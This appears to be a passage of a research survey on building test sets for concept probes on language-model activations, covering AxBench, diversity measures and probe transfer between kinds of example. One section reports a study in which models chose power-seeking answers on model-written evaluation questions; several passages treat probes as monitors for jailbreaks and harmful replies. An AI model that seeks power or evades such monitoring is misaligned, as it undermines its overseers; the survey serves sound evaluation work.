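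Counting gambling terms is a good way to detect the concept "terms related to online gambling". The paper prints ten sample concepts, and five of their descriptions use the word "terms" or "references". Others concern C++ syntax and the layout attributes of a user interface. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic descriptions lean towards individual tokens and miss more abstract ideas. When word counting scores high on a concept about words, the concept itself explains the score, which would stay high on human-written text.

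*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) shows how much this depends on the concept. A classifier using weighted counts of words and word pairs reached an AUROC of 0.90 on toxicity and 0.98 on jailbreaking (attempts to get a model to break its safety rules), where slurs and stock phrases are strong clues. It did worse on sentiment, because a phrase like "not bad" is praise but the classifier responds mostly to "bad".

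AxBench's published averages can't separate these causes, but fairly easy experiments could. Having one model write both classes would remove the difference in generating model. Testing the same word counter on positives from a second generator would show how much it depends on GPT-4o mini's vocabulary. Scoring the "terms related to" concepts separately from the rest would show how much of the result comes from these lexical concepts.

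### A recipe that starts from real text

*PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026), which collects existing passages instead of generating them, gives some idea of how the choice of negatives can affect detection scores. It draws 37,693 passages from 20 public datasets and covers 17 concepts, each with 600 test passages. It compares ways of merging a passage's token activations into a single vector, which a linear probe then scores. The best merging method reached a mean AUROC of only 0.78.

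The difference from AxBench's 0.94 cannot all be attributed to real text, because the concepts differ too. Comparing concepts within PoolBench is more informative. For seven concepts, including hedging, causation and contrast, the negatives are the same passages with the words that signal the concept removed or replaced by rule, so topic and author match almost exactly. For the other ten, such as academic tone and bureaucratic language, the negatives come from different sources.

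All six concepts with AUROCs above 0.90 have negatives from different sources, while the five hardest, on which probes did little better than chance, all have rewritten negatives. Part of the reason must be that hedging is subtler than bureaucratic prose. But the split is also what we would expect if differences between sources make detection easier. AxBench's ordinary negatives differ from its positives in both topic and author.

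### What AxBench does to prevent narrowness

AxBench is built more carefully than a set made by asking a model for 72 texts about gambling. Its seed instructions come from outside the generator, with 1,000 per genre for training and a separate 1,000 for testing. Using outside seeds is a common remedy for repetition, and here it means no two calls need to start from the same request. Because the test seeds are separate, a detector also cannot succeed by memorising the subjects of the training texts. Asking the generator to avoid the description's own words makes simple keyword matching harder, and the hard negatives penalise it directly.

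Any given concept is absent from most real text, so Wu and colleagues also added 3,600 negatives to each concept's test, reducing the share of positives to about 1%. They then measured F1, which combines the share of a detector's flags that are correct with the share of positives it finds. The ranking of the methods barely changed.

That result supports using the benchmark for its main purpose, comparing methods, but it is weaker evidence of how a detector would perform in use. The team chose each threshold to maximise F1, apparently on the test data itself, whereas a working monitor would need a threshold before the correct labels were known. The extra negatives are presumably ordinary, since the recipe produces only a few hard negatives per concept. Adding thousands of easy negatives tests whether a detector avoids flagging unrelated text, but not whether it can distinguish similar concepts,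 such as gambling and day trading.

The recipe could also affect the ranking. If two methods both use the generating model's style, their scores rise together and the comparison between them stays fair. But a method that cannot learn from the training texts, such as the original sparse autoencoder, doesn't get that help.

### What later work changed

Most later changes to AxBench concern steering. Wu, Yu and colleagues noticed that steering scores varied widely between text, code and maths concepts. They suspected that the seed instructions were the cause, because a maths concept's training examples came from school maths problems while the steering test used general requests. For their experiments on the newer Gemma 3 models, they made new training data with text instructions for every concept.

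AxBench also pairs each positive example with a response to the same instruction that doesn't contain the concept. This removes the difference in topic between the two classes, and a detection benchmark could do the same. The classes still differ in which model wrote them, because GPT-4o mini wrote the positives and the models being steered wrote the paired responses.

The detection test is still used largely unchanged. In May 2026, Rumbelow used it to evaluate a method that sorts activations into regions and picks the region that best matches each concept. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, the method had a mean AUROC of 0.937, the highest among methods that learn their features without labels. The bag of words scores 0.931 on the same set, so the 0.006 lead is weak evidence that the method found anything in the activations beyond what the text's vocabulary already reveals.

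Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues addressed coverage directly in *MAXBENCH* (September 2026). The benchmark, usually written MAxBench, has six concepts: animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years. The team first listed what each concept contains, dividing animals, for example, into mammals, reptiles, birds, amphibians, fish and insects, with five named species or groups in each. GPT-5 then wrote 100 sentences for every entry. The model still chose the words, but the list determined how often each kind appeared, so no single animal could take up half the set.

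MAxBench also introduced a diversity score. The team steers a model towards a concept many times, has another model list every animal (or plant, or country) in the outputs, and calculates how evenly the mentions are spread. The measure is entropy, scaled to run from 0 to 1. With K categories and a share p_i of mentions in category i, the usual form is

H = −Σ p_i log p_i / log K

If 70% of the animals are mammals, 30% are birds and the other four categories are absent, H is 0.34. An even spread over all six gives 1. The team adds one such score for categories to another for individual entries, so the maximum is 2.

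For Gemma-3-1B, the smallest model tested, asking for the concept produced outputs with a diversity of 0.90. Steering with a difference-of-means direction gave 1.42, and the best methods gave about 1.5. Asking scored lower partly because the model often left the concept out, and an output without an animal cannot add to the variety of animals. On larger models, no steering method consistently beat asking.

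The diversity score measures the outputs of steered models, not the examples in a test set, and MAxBench does not measure detection. But the same calculation would work on a generated set. A researcher could list the forms of gambling in AxBench's 72 positives and check whether nearly all of them are casino games. This would require a list of categories, which AxBench doesn't have and which would be hard to make. MAxBench puts anything outside its categories under "other", so if sports betting were not a listed category, the score would not show that it was missing.

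Drawing up a list doesn't prevent prototypical examples either. MAxBench's sentence for "spinach" mentions Popeye, its sentence for "Egypt" mentions the Great Pyramid, and its sentence for "lion" mentions the king of the beasts. Gemma-3-27B's most likely next word was the right animal for 82% of the animal sentences. This predictability is useful in MAxBench because the model must represent the right animal just before the word appears. If the sentences were used to test a detector, they would cover all six categories of animal but show nearly every animal in its most familiar form.

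## Measuring repetition and the spread of topics

A published generation method suggests what a set of examples will lack, but finding out what the set contains requires examining the texts. The fastest checks take seconds and may make the slower ones unnecessary. Each check works best when run separately on the positive and negative examples, because a combined score counts the difference between the two classes as variety.

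### Counting repeated wording

The first step is to delete exact duplicates, sort the remaining texts by their opening words and count how many begin alike. For example, sorting would group together 150 posts that start with "Oh, great".

Near-duplicates that differ in the middle are harder to spot. For *Visualizing Linguistic Diversity of Text Datasets Synthesized by Large Language Models*, Reif, Kahng and Petridis (2023) talked to Google engineers and researchers who generate datasets. Near-duplicates were one of the most common complaints. For example, many generated music requests were copies of "music that sounds like nature" with a word or two changed.

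The team's tool scores two texts by counting the words or short sequences they share and dividing by the length of the longer text. "Music that sounds like nature" and "music that sounds like rain" share four words out of five, so they score 0.8. If each word is replaced by its part of speech, the two requests are identical and score 1. Comparing parts of speech catches sentence patterns that recur with different words. A person still has to read the matches, because repetition is sometimes useful. For example, one user found requests for the best music of the 70s and 90s and wanted the other decades too.

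Compression gives a quick score for a whole set. A program such as gzip shortens a file by replacing repeated strings with references to earlier copies, so repetitive text shrinks more:

compression ratio = size of the joined texts / size after compression

A higher compression ratio means more repetition. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) reports a ratio of 2.6 for Dolly, a collection of human-written instructions, and 4.2 for Unnatural Instructions, which a language model wrote. Compressing the sequence of parts of speech instead of the words best distinguished human-written from model-written news summaries. Neither kind of compression detects paraphrases. Gzip also misses repeats that are more than 32 kilobytes apart, or roughly 5,000 words.

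N-gram diversity measures repetition in sequences of one to four words. For each length, it divides the number of different sequences by the total number, then adds up the four results:

n-gram diversity = Σ (different n-grams / all n-grams), for n = 1 to 4

The maximum score is 4. Suppose a set contains only "oh great another meeting" and "oh great another email". Joined, they have 5 different words out of 8, 5 different pairs out of 7, 5 different triples out of 6, and 5 different four-word sequences out of 5. The score is 0.63 + 0.71 + 0.83 + 1 = 3.17. This measure detects a narrow vocabulary, but synonyms alone can raise the score.

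Self-repetition looks for longer stock phrases shared between texts. For each four-word sequence in a text, N is the number of other texts that contain it, and the text's score is

self-repetition = log(ΣN + 1)

The set's score is the average over its texts. The two posts about meetings and email share only three words in a row, so they score zero. Self-repetition therefore misses short repeated openings, which is another reason to count them directly.

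*Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* recommends reporting the compression ratio, self-repetition and Self-BLEU because the three are not closely correlated. Self-BLEU measures word overlap between every pair of texts, which is slow for large collections but not for a test set of a few hundred texts.

### Comparing meanings

Detecting paraphrases requires embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual similarity score for two embeddings is close to 1 for near-identical texts and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The mean embedding similarity is the average of this score over all pairs of texts, and the mean distance is one minus that average.

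The average can hide groups of copies, since most pairs in a large set come from different groups. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, proposed a measure that works more like a count. It estimates how many completely different texts would be as varied as the set. The calculation starts with a grid K of the similarities between all n texts, with 1 for each text's similarity to itself. After dividing the grid by n, it finds the eigenvalues λ, which are the factors by which the grid stretches or shrinks certain lists of numbers. These eigenvalues are never negative and add up to 1, so they can be treated as shares:

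Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ ln λ)

Take four texts that form two identical pairs, with no similarity between the pairs:

| | A | A | B | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **A** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **B** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **B** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Dividing by 4 turns each 1 into 0.25. Multiplying the new grid by the list (1, 1, 0, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), which is half the original list, so one eigenvalue is 0.5. The list (0, 0, 1, 1) gives another eigenvalue of 0.5. These two add up to 1, so the other two eigenvalues must be 0 and add nothing to the sum below. The sum −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.5 ln 0.5) equals ln 2, and exp(ln 2) = 2, so the four texts are as varied as two completely different ones.

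The same arithmetic for 100 texts shows how little the average responds to copies:

| Contents of the set | Mean distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 different texts, 10 copies of each | 0.90 | 10 |
| 50 different texts, 2 copies of each | 0.98 | 50 |
| 100 different texts | 0.99 | 100 |

Friedman and Dieng found that one molecule-generating program ranked among the most diverse by mean distance but last by Vendi score, because its output contained clusters of identical or nearly identical molecules.

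The Vendi score also falls when one group dominates. If 150 of 200 sarcastic posts were identical and the other 50 were completely unlike them and one another, the set would contain 51 different posts but score only 4.7. A low score is therefore a reason to look for a dominant group, but it doesn't prove that everything else is missing. A high score can also mislead, because random noise scores high. The score also depends on the similarity measure, and a measure that is too sensitive makes every set look diverse.

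DCScore, which Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Diversity in Synthetic Datasets*, designed for generated data, starts from the same grid. It treats each text as its own category and calculates the probability of assigning the text to that category instead of to another text's:

DCScore = Σᵢ [exp(Kᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(Kᵢⱼ/τ)]

A text with close copies shares its probability with them, which lowers the total. τ controls how sharply the score separates similar texts. For the two identical pairs, DCScore is 2.00 when τ is 0.1 but 1.46 when τ is 1, so scores computed with different values of τ are not comparable. A small τ makes the score easier to read as a count, but Zhu and colleagues found that scores with a low τ generally tracked diversity less well.

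The main test of DCScore was whether it rose with the generator's temperature. The rank correlation was at least 0.98, about the same as for the Vendi score. But a simple count of distinct n-grams also reached at least 0.97, and temperature affects wording more than subject, so the test provides little evidence that DCScore would detect a narrow range of subjects. Agreement with three human judges was lower, at 0.79 to 0.90. It was weakest where many texts opened identically, because DCScore took account of the shared openings, which the judges ignored. This sensitivity is an advantage for finding repeated openings. DCScore is also faster than the Vendi score for some similarity functions, but the difference hardly matters for a few hundred texts.

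Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, ran a more demanding test on 21 measures. They built sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences, varying the number of topics, how evenly the sentences were spread over them, or how unrelated the topics were, and checked whether each measure ranked the sets correctly. Graph Entropy, which summarises a network built from the embeddings, did best, with an average rank correlation of 0.88. The Vendi score reached 0.77. Mean distance, the most widely used measure, did much worse, and the team advises against using it.

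No measure responded to only one of the three changes, so a fall in the Vendi score may mean that topics have disappeared or that one has become more common. Su and colleagues tested only the order of the scores, so their results don't show how large a difference has to be to matter.

The choice of embedding model determines what kind of variety these measures detect. *emb-diversity* (2026) compares human and model-written essays on the same topics. The Vendi scores were close when the embedding captured meaning, at 89.0 for human essays and 83.8 for model-written ones. When it captured style, the human score was about twice as high (3.3 versus 1.57), so measuring only meaning would have missed most of the difference.

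### Matching length and finding a reference

Longer texts tend to look more repetitive because they reuse common words and keep returning to the same names. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* includes a clear example, in which news articles have a higher compression ratio than their own first three sentences. To control for length, the team cut all texts based on the same article to the length of the shortest:

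| Source | Average length | Ratio, full text | Ratio, cut to equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 452 | 2.62 | 2.27 |
| First three sentences | 76 | 2.37 | 2.27 |
| Human summaries | 52 | 2.28 | 2.19 |
| GPT-4 summaries | 55 | 2.36 | 2.29 |
| Llama-2 summaries | 107 | 2.54 | 2.96 |
| StableLM summaries | 133 | 2.72 | 2.39 |

The gap between the articles and their openings disappears. The order of the models also changes, and Llama-2 replaces StableLM as the most repetitive.

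Truncation discards any repetition near the end of a text, such as a stock closing line. It also requires recalculating every score when a source with shorter texts is added. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) instead draws ten random blocks of 16 tokens at a time and averages the Vendi score over 200 draws. The sets being compared must also contain the same number of texts, because a set of 50 cannot have a Vendi score above 50.

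Even when texts are matched for length, no single compression ratio marks them as diverse. Essays that people wrote without help, averaging 375 words, had a ratio of 2.90. The news articles had a ratio of 2.62, although they were longer. People wrote both, so the difference probably comes from the task. A ratio of 2.8 would be high for the news articles but low for the essays.

The most useful comparison is therefore with human writing from the same task. In Friedman and Dieng's test on image captions, five human captions of one picture had an average Vendi score of 4.88, while five from a model using a standard decoding method scored about 3.

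To make the same comparison for a concept, a researcher would:

1. collect human-written texts that express the concept in the same format, such as social media posts
2. cut both sets to the same length and draw the same number of texts from each
3. score both with the same embedding model and settings
4. repeat the draws many times to see how much the scores vary by chance

*Mind the Gap* (2025) measures the overlap between generated and human texts directly, using recall, the share of human texts that have a generated text nearby. A human text counts as near a generated text if it is closer than that generated text's third-nearest neighbour in the generated set. A set of very varied texts on the wrong subjects could have a high Vendi score but would have low recall.

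### Listing the missing topics

*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that embedding similarity can measure how much two datasets differ but not how they differ. To describe the difference, a researcher has to sort both datasets into topics and compare the two lists of topics.

For a university chatbot, Kucia and Gawlik (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, compared 322 questions from students with 1,851 that Google's Gemini Notebook wrote from the university's documents. Two annotators derived categories by hand from the student questions, then applied them unchanged to the generated ones. The order matters because categories drawn from the generated questions could not include anything the generator had left out.

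| Category | Student questions | Generated questions |
|---|---|---|
| Class schedule | 27.0% | 8.3% |
| Academic calendar | 7.5% | 0% |
| Internships | 2.2% | 9.7% |
| Thesis procedures | 1.2% | 6.3% |

The generated questions were spread more evenly over the categories, so they would score higher on a diversity measure based on evenness, but none of them was about the academic calendar. Generating more questions would probably not have helped, since a random sample of 165 already covered 93% of the categories found in all 1,851.

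The Jensen–Shannon divergence summarises such a comparison in one number. If P and Q are the two lists of topic shares and M is their average, then

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

With logarithms to base 2, the divergence is 0 for identical shares and 1 for lists with no topic in common. If half of the human texts about gambling were about casinos and half about sports betting, while all the generated ones were about casinos, the divergence would be 0.31. Kucia and Gawlik measured 0.203. Random samples of 165 generated questions differed from the full generated set by 0.016 on average, so chance variation in small samples cannot explain the gap.

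For larger collections, clustering can replace most of the hand-tagging. In *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026) split 1,000 human reviews of each book into sentences and grouped the sentences by embedding. They then assigned sentences from other human and generated reviews to these groups. With a plain prompt, five models covered 41% to 73% of the groups. To find out what was missing, they had a language model label each group from its five most central sentences.

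Automatically formed groups need checking, so Majer and colleagues gave a model four sentences from one group and one from another. The model picked out the odd one 72 to 95% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Coverage is also a lenient measure, because one sentence is enough to count a group as covered. When the team grouped whole reviews by the mix of points in them, coverage fell to between 29% and 43%. Human reviews held back from the clustering covered 98%, so nearly full coverage was achievable.

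Some fields have a ready-made list of topics. *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026) applies a standard medical classification to original and rewritten notes, and finds that models tended to leave out medical devices and body spaces or junctions. Where no human set exists, a researcher can draw up a list of required topics. *BhashaKritika* (2025), which presents a collection of text for Indian languages, flags any topic on its list whose similarity to the existing clusters is below 0.4.

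A language model can also look for differences that nobody thought to tag. In *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3 propose descriptions that fit one set of texts better than another, such as "is military-related", and checked these descriptions on more samples. The best version of their method gave a description similar to the human-written one in 76% of 54 tasks.

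### When model-written and human-written questions disagree

When sets of questions differ in topic, results can also differ greatly. In 2022, Anthropic published about 24,500 multiple-choice questions that test language models for 16 tendencies or abilities, including power-seeking and willingness to coordinate with other AI systems. People wrote roughly a third of the questions and a language model wrote the rest. In 2024, researchers in the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme gave both parts to GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, and counted how often each model chose the answer that indicated the tendency.

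The rates differed by an average of 14 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Haiku, although they should have been similar if the human-written and model-written questions measured the same thing equally well. The differences were statistically significant in 14 of the 16 categories. The largest gap was for power-seeking, where Haiku chose the power-seeking answer to 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the model-written ones. The 88% may be wrong, because the researchers also found that the model-written answer keys for power-seeking and wealth-seeking were inverted. If they used the inverted key to calculate it, the correct figure would be 12%.

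Embeddings of the human-written and model-written questions formed separate clusters. For power-seeking, a simple classifier could distinguish the two with 99% accuracy, although the researchers struggled to do so when reading individual questions.

They then generated new questions with newer models, reusing the original definitions and examples. This narrowed the gap in answers to 2 to 3 points, but only after they had extracted the main topics of the human-written questions, such as the US presidency and decisions about supervising others, and put them in the prompts. The classifier's accuracy fell to 70%. Topics probably don't explain the whole improvement, because the generator had also changed, and the original model-written questions had inconsistent formatting, missing text and duplicates.

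The human questions were also an imperfect standard. A language model gave them an average quality score of 7.2 out of 10, compared with 8.1 for the original model-written questions. The researchers left the human topics out of their final sets to avoid inheriting the human writers' omissions. They also measured how much of the embedding space each set spanned and how evenly it varied across the dimensions of that space. The final sets scored 2.9% higher than the original model-written sets on the first measure and 1% lower on the second, so there was little change on either.

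The study tested how models behave when they answer questions. It did not test concept detectors, so it does not estimate how much missing topics would change a detector's AUROC.

### Varied wording with missing kinds

A generated set can score well on diversity measures and still lack the kinds of examples it needs, partly because language models vary their vocabulary well. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) shows that where people mostly wrote "important", models used a wider range of words, including "crucial", "significant" and "authoritative". In *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (2025), model-written texts scored 43.0 on a measure of varied vocabulary, while human-written texts scored 38.5.

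Embedding measures can be misleading in a similar way. AxBench's positive examples for gambling would probably score as diverse because the answers are about unrelated subjects, even if many use the same comparison with roulette. Zhu and colleagues advise measuring only the parts of an example whose variety affects the trained model. For AxBench, that could mean extracting the phrases about gambling and scoring only those.

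Comparing the topics in a generated set with those in a human set comes closer to measuring coverage, but it can miss differences in kind within a topic. An open insult about a meeting and a deadpan remark about one both belong under "work", so a generated set could match the human topics exactly and contain no deadpan sarcasm.

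## Testing whether one kind of example covers the others

A kind that is missing from the training data matters only if a probe cannot learn to recognise it from the other kinds. A probe trained on tense chatbot conversations might also pick out a dangerous operation in a surgeon's notes, in which case a researcher could leave such notes out at little cost. Checkervarty published a test for this in October 2026:

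1. list the kinds of case that the concept covers
2. have a generator write examples of every kind, and tag each example with its kind
3. train a probe on the examples of one kind
4. score it on the examples of the other kinds

An AUROC near 1 in the last step means that the kinds can stand in for one another, while an AUROC near 0.5 means that the probe needs training examples of each kind. If probes transfer poorly between kinds, a good score on the kinds in a test set is also little evidence of how the probe would do on a kind that the set lacks.

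### Three concepts and fourteen kinds

Checkervarty applied the test to three concepts, using fourteen evaluation sets with 6,462 conversations in total. Each evaluation set represents one kind:

| Concept | Kinds |
|---|---|
| The situation is high-stakes | Chatbot conversations; clinical notes; doctor–patient dialogues; AI agents calling software tools |
| The reply could harm a person | An AI making decisions for an institution; advice on personal dilemmas; requests that call for a refusal; everyday requests answered directly |
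| The reply follows the instruction | Six ways of failing: unjustified refusal; an answer based on a stereotype; contradicting a supplied document; embellishing a text; answering an earlier question again in a dialogue; doing so after receiving a new document |

The high-stakes sets are those McKenzie and colleagues used to test their probe. For the other two concepts, nine of the ten sets consist of paired replies to the same user message, one with the concept and one without. A probe that recognised only the topic would therefore score 0.5 on those nine sets.

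Four generators (Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B) each wrote 600 examples per concept and prompt. Checkervarty trained probes on 10 to 590 of these examples, with eight random draws for most sample sizes, and repeated the main experiment on four models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The transfer results come from the largest, Gemma-3-27B-IT.

A language model tagged every generated example twice, and the two passes agreed on 90 to 99% of the examples in each set. A hand check of 180 examples matched every tag. One kind, embellishment, had almost no examples of replies that followed the instruction, even though the prompt requested each kind in turn. Such a reply is an accurate answer about a text, so the model may have mistagged it as a faithful answer about a supplied document. Checkervarty could not test that kind on generated text.

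For comparison, the researchers ran the same test on what they call real examples. These come from the same existing datasets as the evaluation sets but share no conversations with them. Some of the text is not human-written, such as the unjustified refusals, which come from a template.

### How many examples a probe needs

As the number of training examples n grows, a probe's AUROC rises and then levels off. Checkervarty fitted each of these learning curves with the formula

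A(n) = L + (U − L) / (1 + (n/m)^(−k))

Here L is the starting AUROC, U is the AUROC the curve approaches, and k sets how steeply the curve rises. When n equals m, the denominator is 2 and the probe has made half of its total gain, so m is called the half-gain size.

The median half-gain size was 22 examples for high-stakes, 22 for harmful replies and 164 for instruction-following. If L is 0.5, U is 0.95 and k is 1, a probe trained on 80 examples reaches an AUROC of 0.85 when its half-gain size is 22, but only 0.65 when it is 164. The half-gain size is for comparing concepts and is too small to serve as a target, since getting 90% of the gain takes nine times that many examples when k is 1.

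In the measured curves, when the prompt named the kinds of example, cutting the training set from 590 examples to 80 lowered scores by at most 0.024 for high-stakes probes and 0.055 for harmful-reply probes. Scores for instruction-following probes fell by 0.076 to 0.208, depending on the generator. Two of the three smaller models also needed the most data for instruction-following, while the smallest, Llama-3.2-1B, could barely learn it.

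Across 383 curves, the concept and kind together accounted for 42 to 45% of the variance in the logarithm of the half-gain size. The generator, the probed model and the prompt accounted for less than 10%. But within instruction-following, the generator accounted for 22 to 25%, about as much as the kind did.

### Measuring how far the kinds substitute

There are two possible reasons why instruction-following needs more data. Each kind of failure might be hard to learn, or examples of one kind might be little help with the others. To separate them, Checkervarty built three training sets for each kind: one with only that kind, one with every kind, and one with every kind except that one. All three probes then faced the evaluation set for that kind. Two statistics compare their learning curves, and a third needs no curves:

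- **R** is the half-gain size of the mixed set divided by that of the single-kind set. It estimates how many mixed examples are worth one example of the right kind.
- **G** is the gain in AUROC from the set without the right kind, as a share of the gain from the whole set.
- **T** is the AUROC of a probe trained on one kind and scored on the other kinds from the same source.

Suppose a set has equal numbers of six kinds. If five of them teach the probe nothing about the sixth, only one example in six is useful, and R is 6. If all six are equally useful, R is 1. The medians were:

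| Concept | Examples | Half-gain size, right kind only | Half-gain size, all kinds | R | G | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | Generated | 7 | 8 | 1.2 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| High-stakes | Real | 12 | 16 | 1.5 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Harmful reply | Generated | 7 | 18 | 2.1 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Harmful reply | Real | 9 | 20 | 2.5 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Instruction-following | Generated | 11 | 117 | 5.3 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
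| Instruction-following | Real | 17 | 75 | 4.7 | 0.51 | 0.59 |

Learning a single kind of example takes a similar number of examples for every concept, between 7 and 17. The concepts differ much more when the kinds are mixed. On generated examples, the half-gain size for instruction-following was about ten times that of the other concepts with mixed kinds, but only 1.6 times with a single kind. On a logarithmic scale, poor transfer between kinds explains 79% of the gap between instruction-following and the other concepts on generated examples, and 66% on real ones.

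R is the median of many separate ratios, so it need not equal the ratio of the two half-gain sizes in the table. The separate ratios vary widely, and for instruction-following on generated text they ranged from 1.1 to 266. On about a third of the main learning curves, the 95% interval for the half-gain size spans more than a factor of ten.

Some kinds of example were exceptions to the pattern for their concept. For doctor–patient dialogues, generated examples of other kinds trained a better probe than generated dialogues. The same was true of everyday requests that the assistant answers directly. But a probe trained on real examples did need requests of that kind, so the generated requests were probably a poor imitation of the real ones.

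The ranking of the concepts is more reliable than any single number, because all three statistics give the same order for both generated and real examples. But it is based on three concepts, one type of linear probe and one author's choice of kinds. Splitting a concept into finer or coarser kinds would change R.

### Why dissimilar examples can still help

The high-stakes kinds substitute for one another even though they look very different, such as a surgeon's report and a software agent deciding whether to issue a tornado warning. A plausible reason is that the probe can use how bad the consequences of a mistake would be in both cases. An unjustified refusal and a repeated answer to an old question have less in common. Both fail to give the user what they asked for, but the evidence of that failure is in different places.

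Comparing reading vectors would not have revealed this. Checkervarty computed a difference-of-means direction for each kind and found that the directions were about as close to perpendicular for high-stakes as for instruction-following. Yet the direction from one kind of high-stakes example classified another kind with an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.82 for instruction-following. This is possible because even a small shift along a direction gives a high AUROC if it is consistent. To find out whether one kind covers another, a researcher therefore has to train a probe on the first and test it on the second.

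*How LLMs Follow Instructions* (Rocchetti and Ferrara, 2026) supports the result for instruction-following. The study trained probes to recognise whether a model had met each of nine requirements, such as a word count, valid JSON formatting or a positive tone. On Llama 3.1 8B, probes for a single requirement had an average accuracy of 0.76, while a general probe trained on all nine had 0.72. On two other models, the general probe's accuracy was 0.07 to 0.08 lower than that of the single-requirement probes. Transfer between requirements was weak and mostly limited to similar skills. The averages include probes from every layer, many of them poor, so they understate the accuracy of the best probes.

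Transfer can also work better in one direction than in the other. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) compares text containing emotional keywords with clinical vignettes that convey emotion without them. In all six model variants, probes transferred better from the vignettes to the keyword-rich text than the reverse. The probes trained on keyword-rich text relied partly on words that the vignettes lack. A researcher who can use only one kind of training example should therefore probably choose the kind with fewer obvious clues.

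### A rule for the size of the training set

Tracing learning curves takes thousands of training runs, while T takes only a few. Checkervarty proposes estimating R from T and the number of kinds, K:

R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

In this formula, R changes linearly with T, from K when transfer is at chance (T = 0.5) to 1 when transfer is perfect (T = 1).

Instruction-following has six kinds. With generated examples, T is 0.80, so the rule gives 1 + 2 × 5 × 0.20 = 3.0. With real examples, T is 0.59, so the rule gives 1 + 2 × 5 × 0.41 = 5.1. The next table compares these estimates with measured values. The measured values in the table are medians over kinds, so they differ slightly from those above, which are medians over every pairing of kind and generator.

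| Concept | K | Rule, generated | Measured, generated | Rule, real | Measured, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | 4 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Harmful reply | 4 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Instruction-following | 6 | 3.0 | 6.3 | 5.1 | 4.7 |

The rule works well on real examples, coming within a factor of two of the measured R for twelve of the fourteen kinds. On generated examples, it came that close for eight of thirteen. Within a single concept, T did not predict which kinds would need more data.

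Multiplying R by the half-gain size for a single kind estimates the half-gain size for a mixed set. For instruction-following, the concept that needs the most data, this gives 17 × 5.1 = 87 real examples, close to the measured 75. For generated examples it gives 11 × 3.0 = 33, but the measured size was 117. A researcher with only generated examples would therefore have underestimated the number needed by a factor of 3.5.

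Checkervarty recommends T partly because a researcher can compute it without real examples. In the experiments, however, training stopped when the probe's performance on a separate collection of real examples stopped improving. A researcher without such a collection would need another way to decide when to stop.

### Generated kinds may be too similar to one another

T was higher on generated examples than on real ones for all three concepts: 0.98 against 0.87 for high-stakes, 0.86 against 0.75 for harmful replies, and 0.80 against 0.59 for instruction-following. A likely explanation is that different kinds of generated examples resemble one another more than different kinds of real examples do, though the study did not test this directly. When one model writes both the clinical notes and the chatbot conversations, it may signal high stakes in the same way in both, so a probe trained on one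 kind can also work on the other.

The same probes' scores on the evaluation sets give some support for this. Probes trained on one generated kind of instruction-following example scored 0.80 on other generated kinds but only 0.66 on the evaluation sets. For high-stakes probes, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.80. The paper prints identical medians for a second, reversed version of the test, so these figures need checking against the released data. The drop could also occur because the generated examples are plainer than the evaluation examples, which would make them easier to classify whatever their kind.

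The low T on real instruction-following examples may also be partly artificial. A probe trained on the real refusals performed close to chance on every other kind of failure. Those refusals come from a template, which the probe may have learned to recognise.

Generated examples also produced worse probes than real examples, even when both were of the right kind. When Checkervarty trained probes only on generated examples of the right kind, the curves levelled off as the number of examples grew, at median AUROCs of 0.84 for instruction-following, 0.95 for high-stakes and 0.96 for harmful replies. With real examples of the right kind, they levelled off at 0.99 to 1.00, so generating more examples from the same prompt would not close the gap. Some of the advantage of real examples probably comes from sharing a source, and sometimes a template, with the evaluation set.

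Better prompts did raise AUROC. For each of six kinds, Claude Opus 5 read the real examples and wrote five prompts of about 500 words, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro generated 600 examples from each prompt. AUROC differed by as much as 0.23 between prompts for the same kind, but the half-gain size barely changed among prompts that stayed close to the real examples. Claude had read the evaluation sets themselves, so the best results are optimistic for anyone working from a smaller sample of real text.

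### Naming the kinds in the prompt

Most researchers can at least write down the kinds they expect. Checkervarty compared a general prompt, containing a definition of the concept and one example, with a detailed prompt that also described every kind and asked for one kind per call. The table gives the AUROC on the evaluation sets, averaged over the four generators:

| Concept | General prompt, 80 examples | General prompt, 590 | Kinds named, 80 | Kinds named, 590 |
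|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Harmful reply | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Instruction-following | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

For high-stakes, 80 examples from the detailed prompt, which named the kinds of example, trained a better probe than 590 from the general prompt. For instruction-following, 80 examples from the detailed prompt worked about as well as 590 from the general one. At 590 examples, naming the kinds raised the instruction-following score by 0.14 to 0.18 with three generators, but by only 0.03 with Nemotron. It made almost no difference for harmful replies, where the general prompt already did well.

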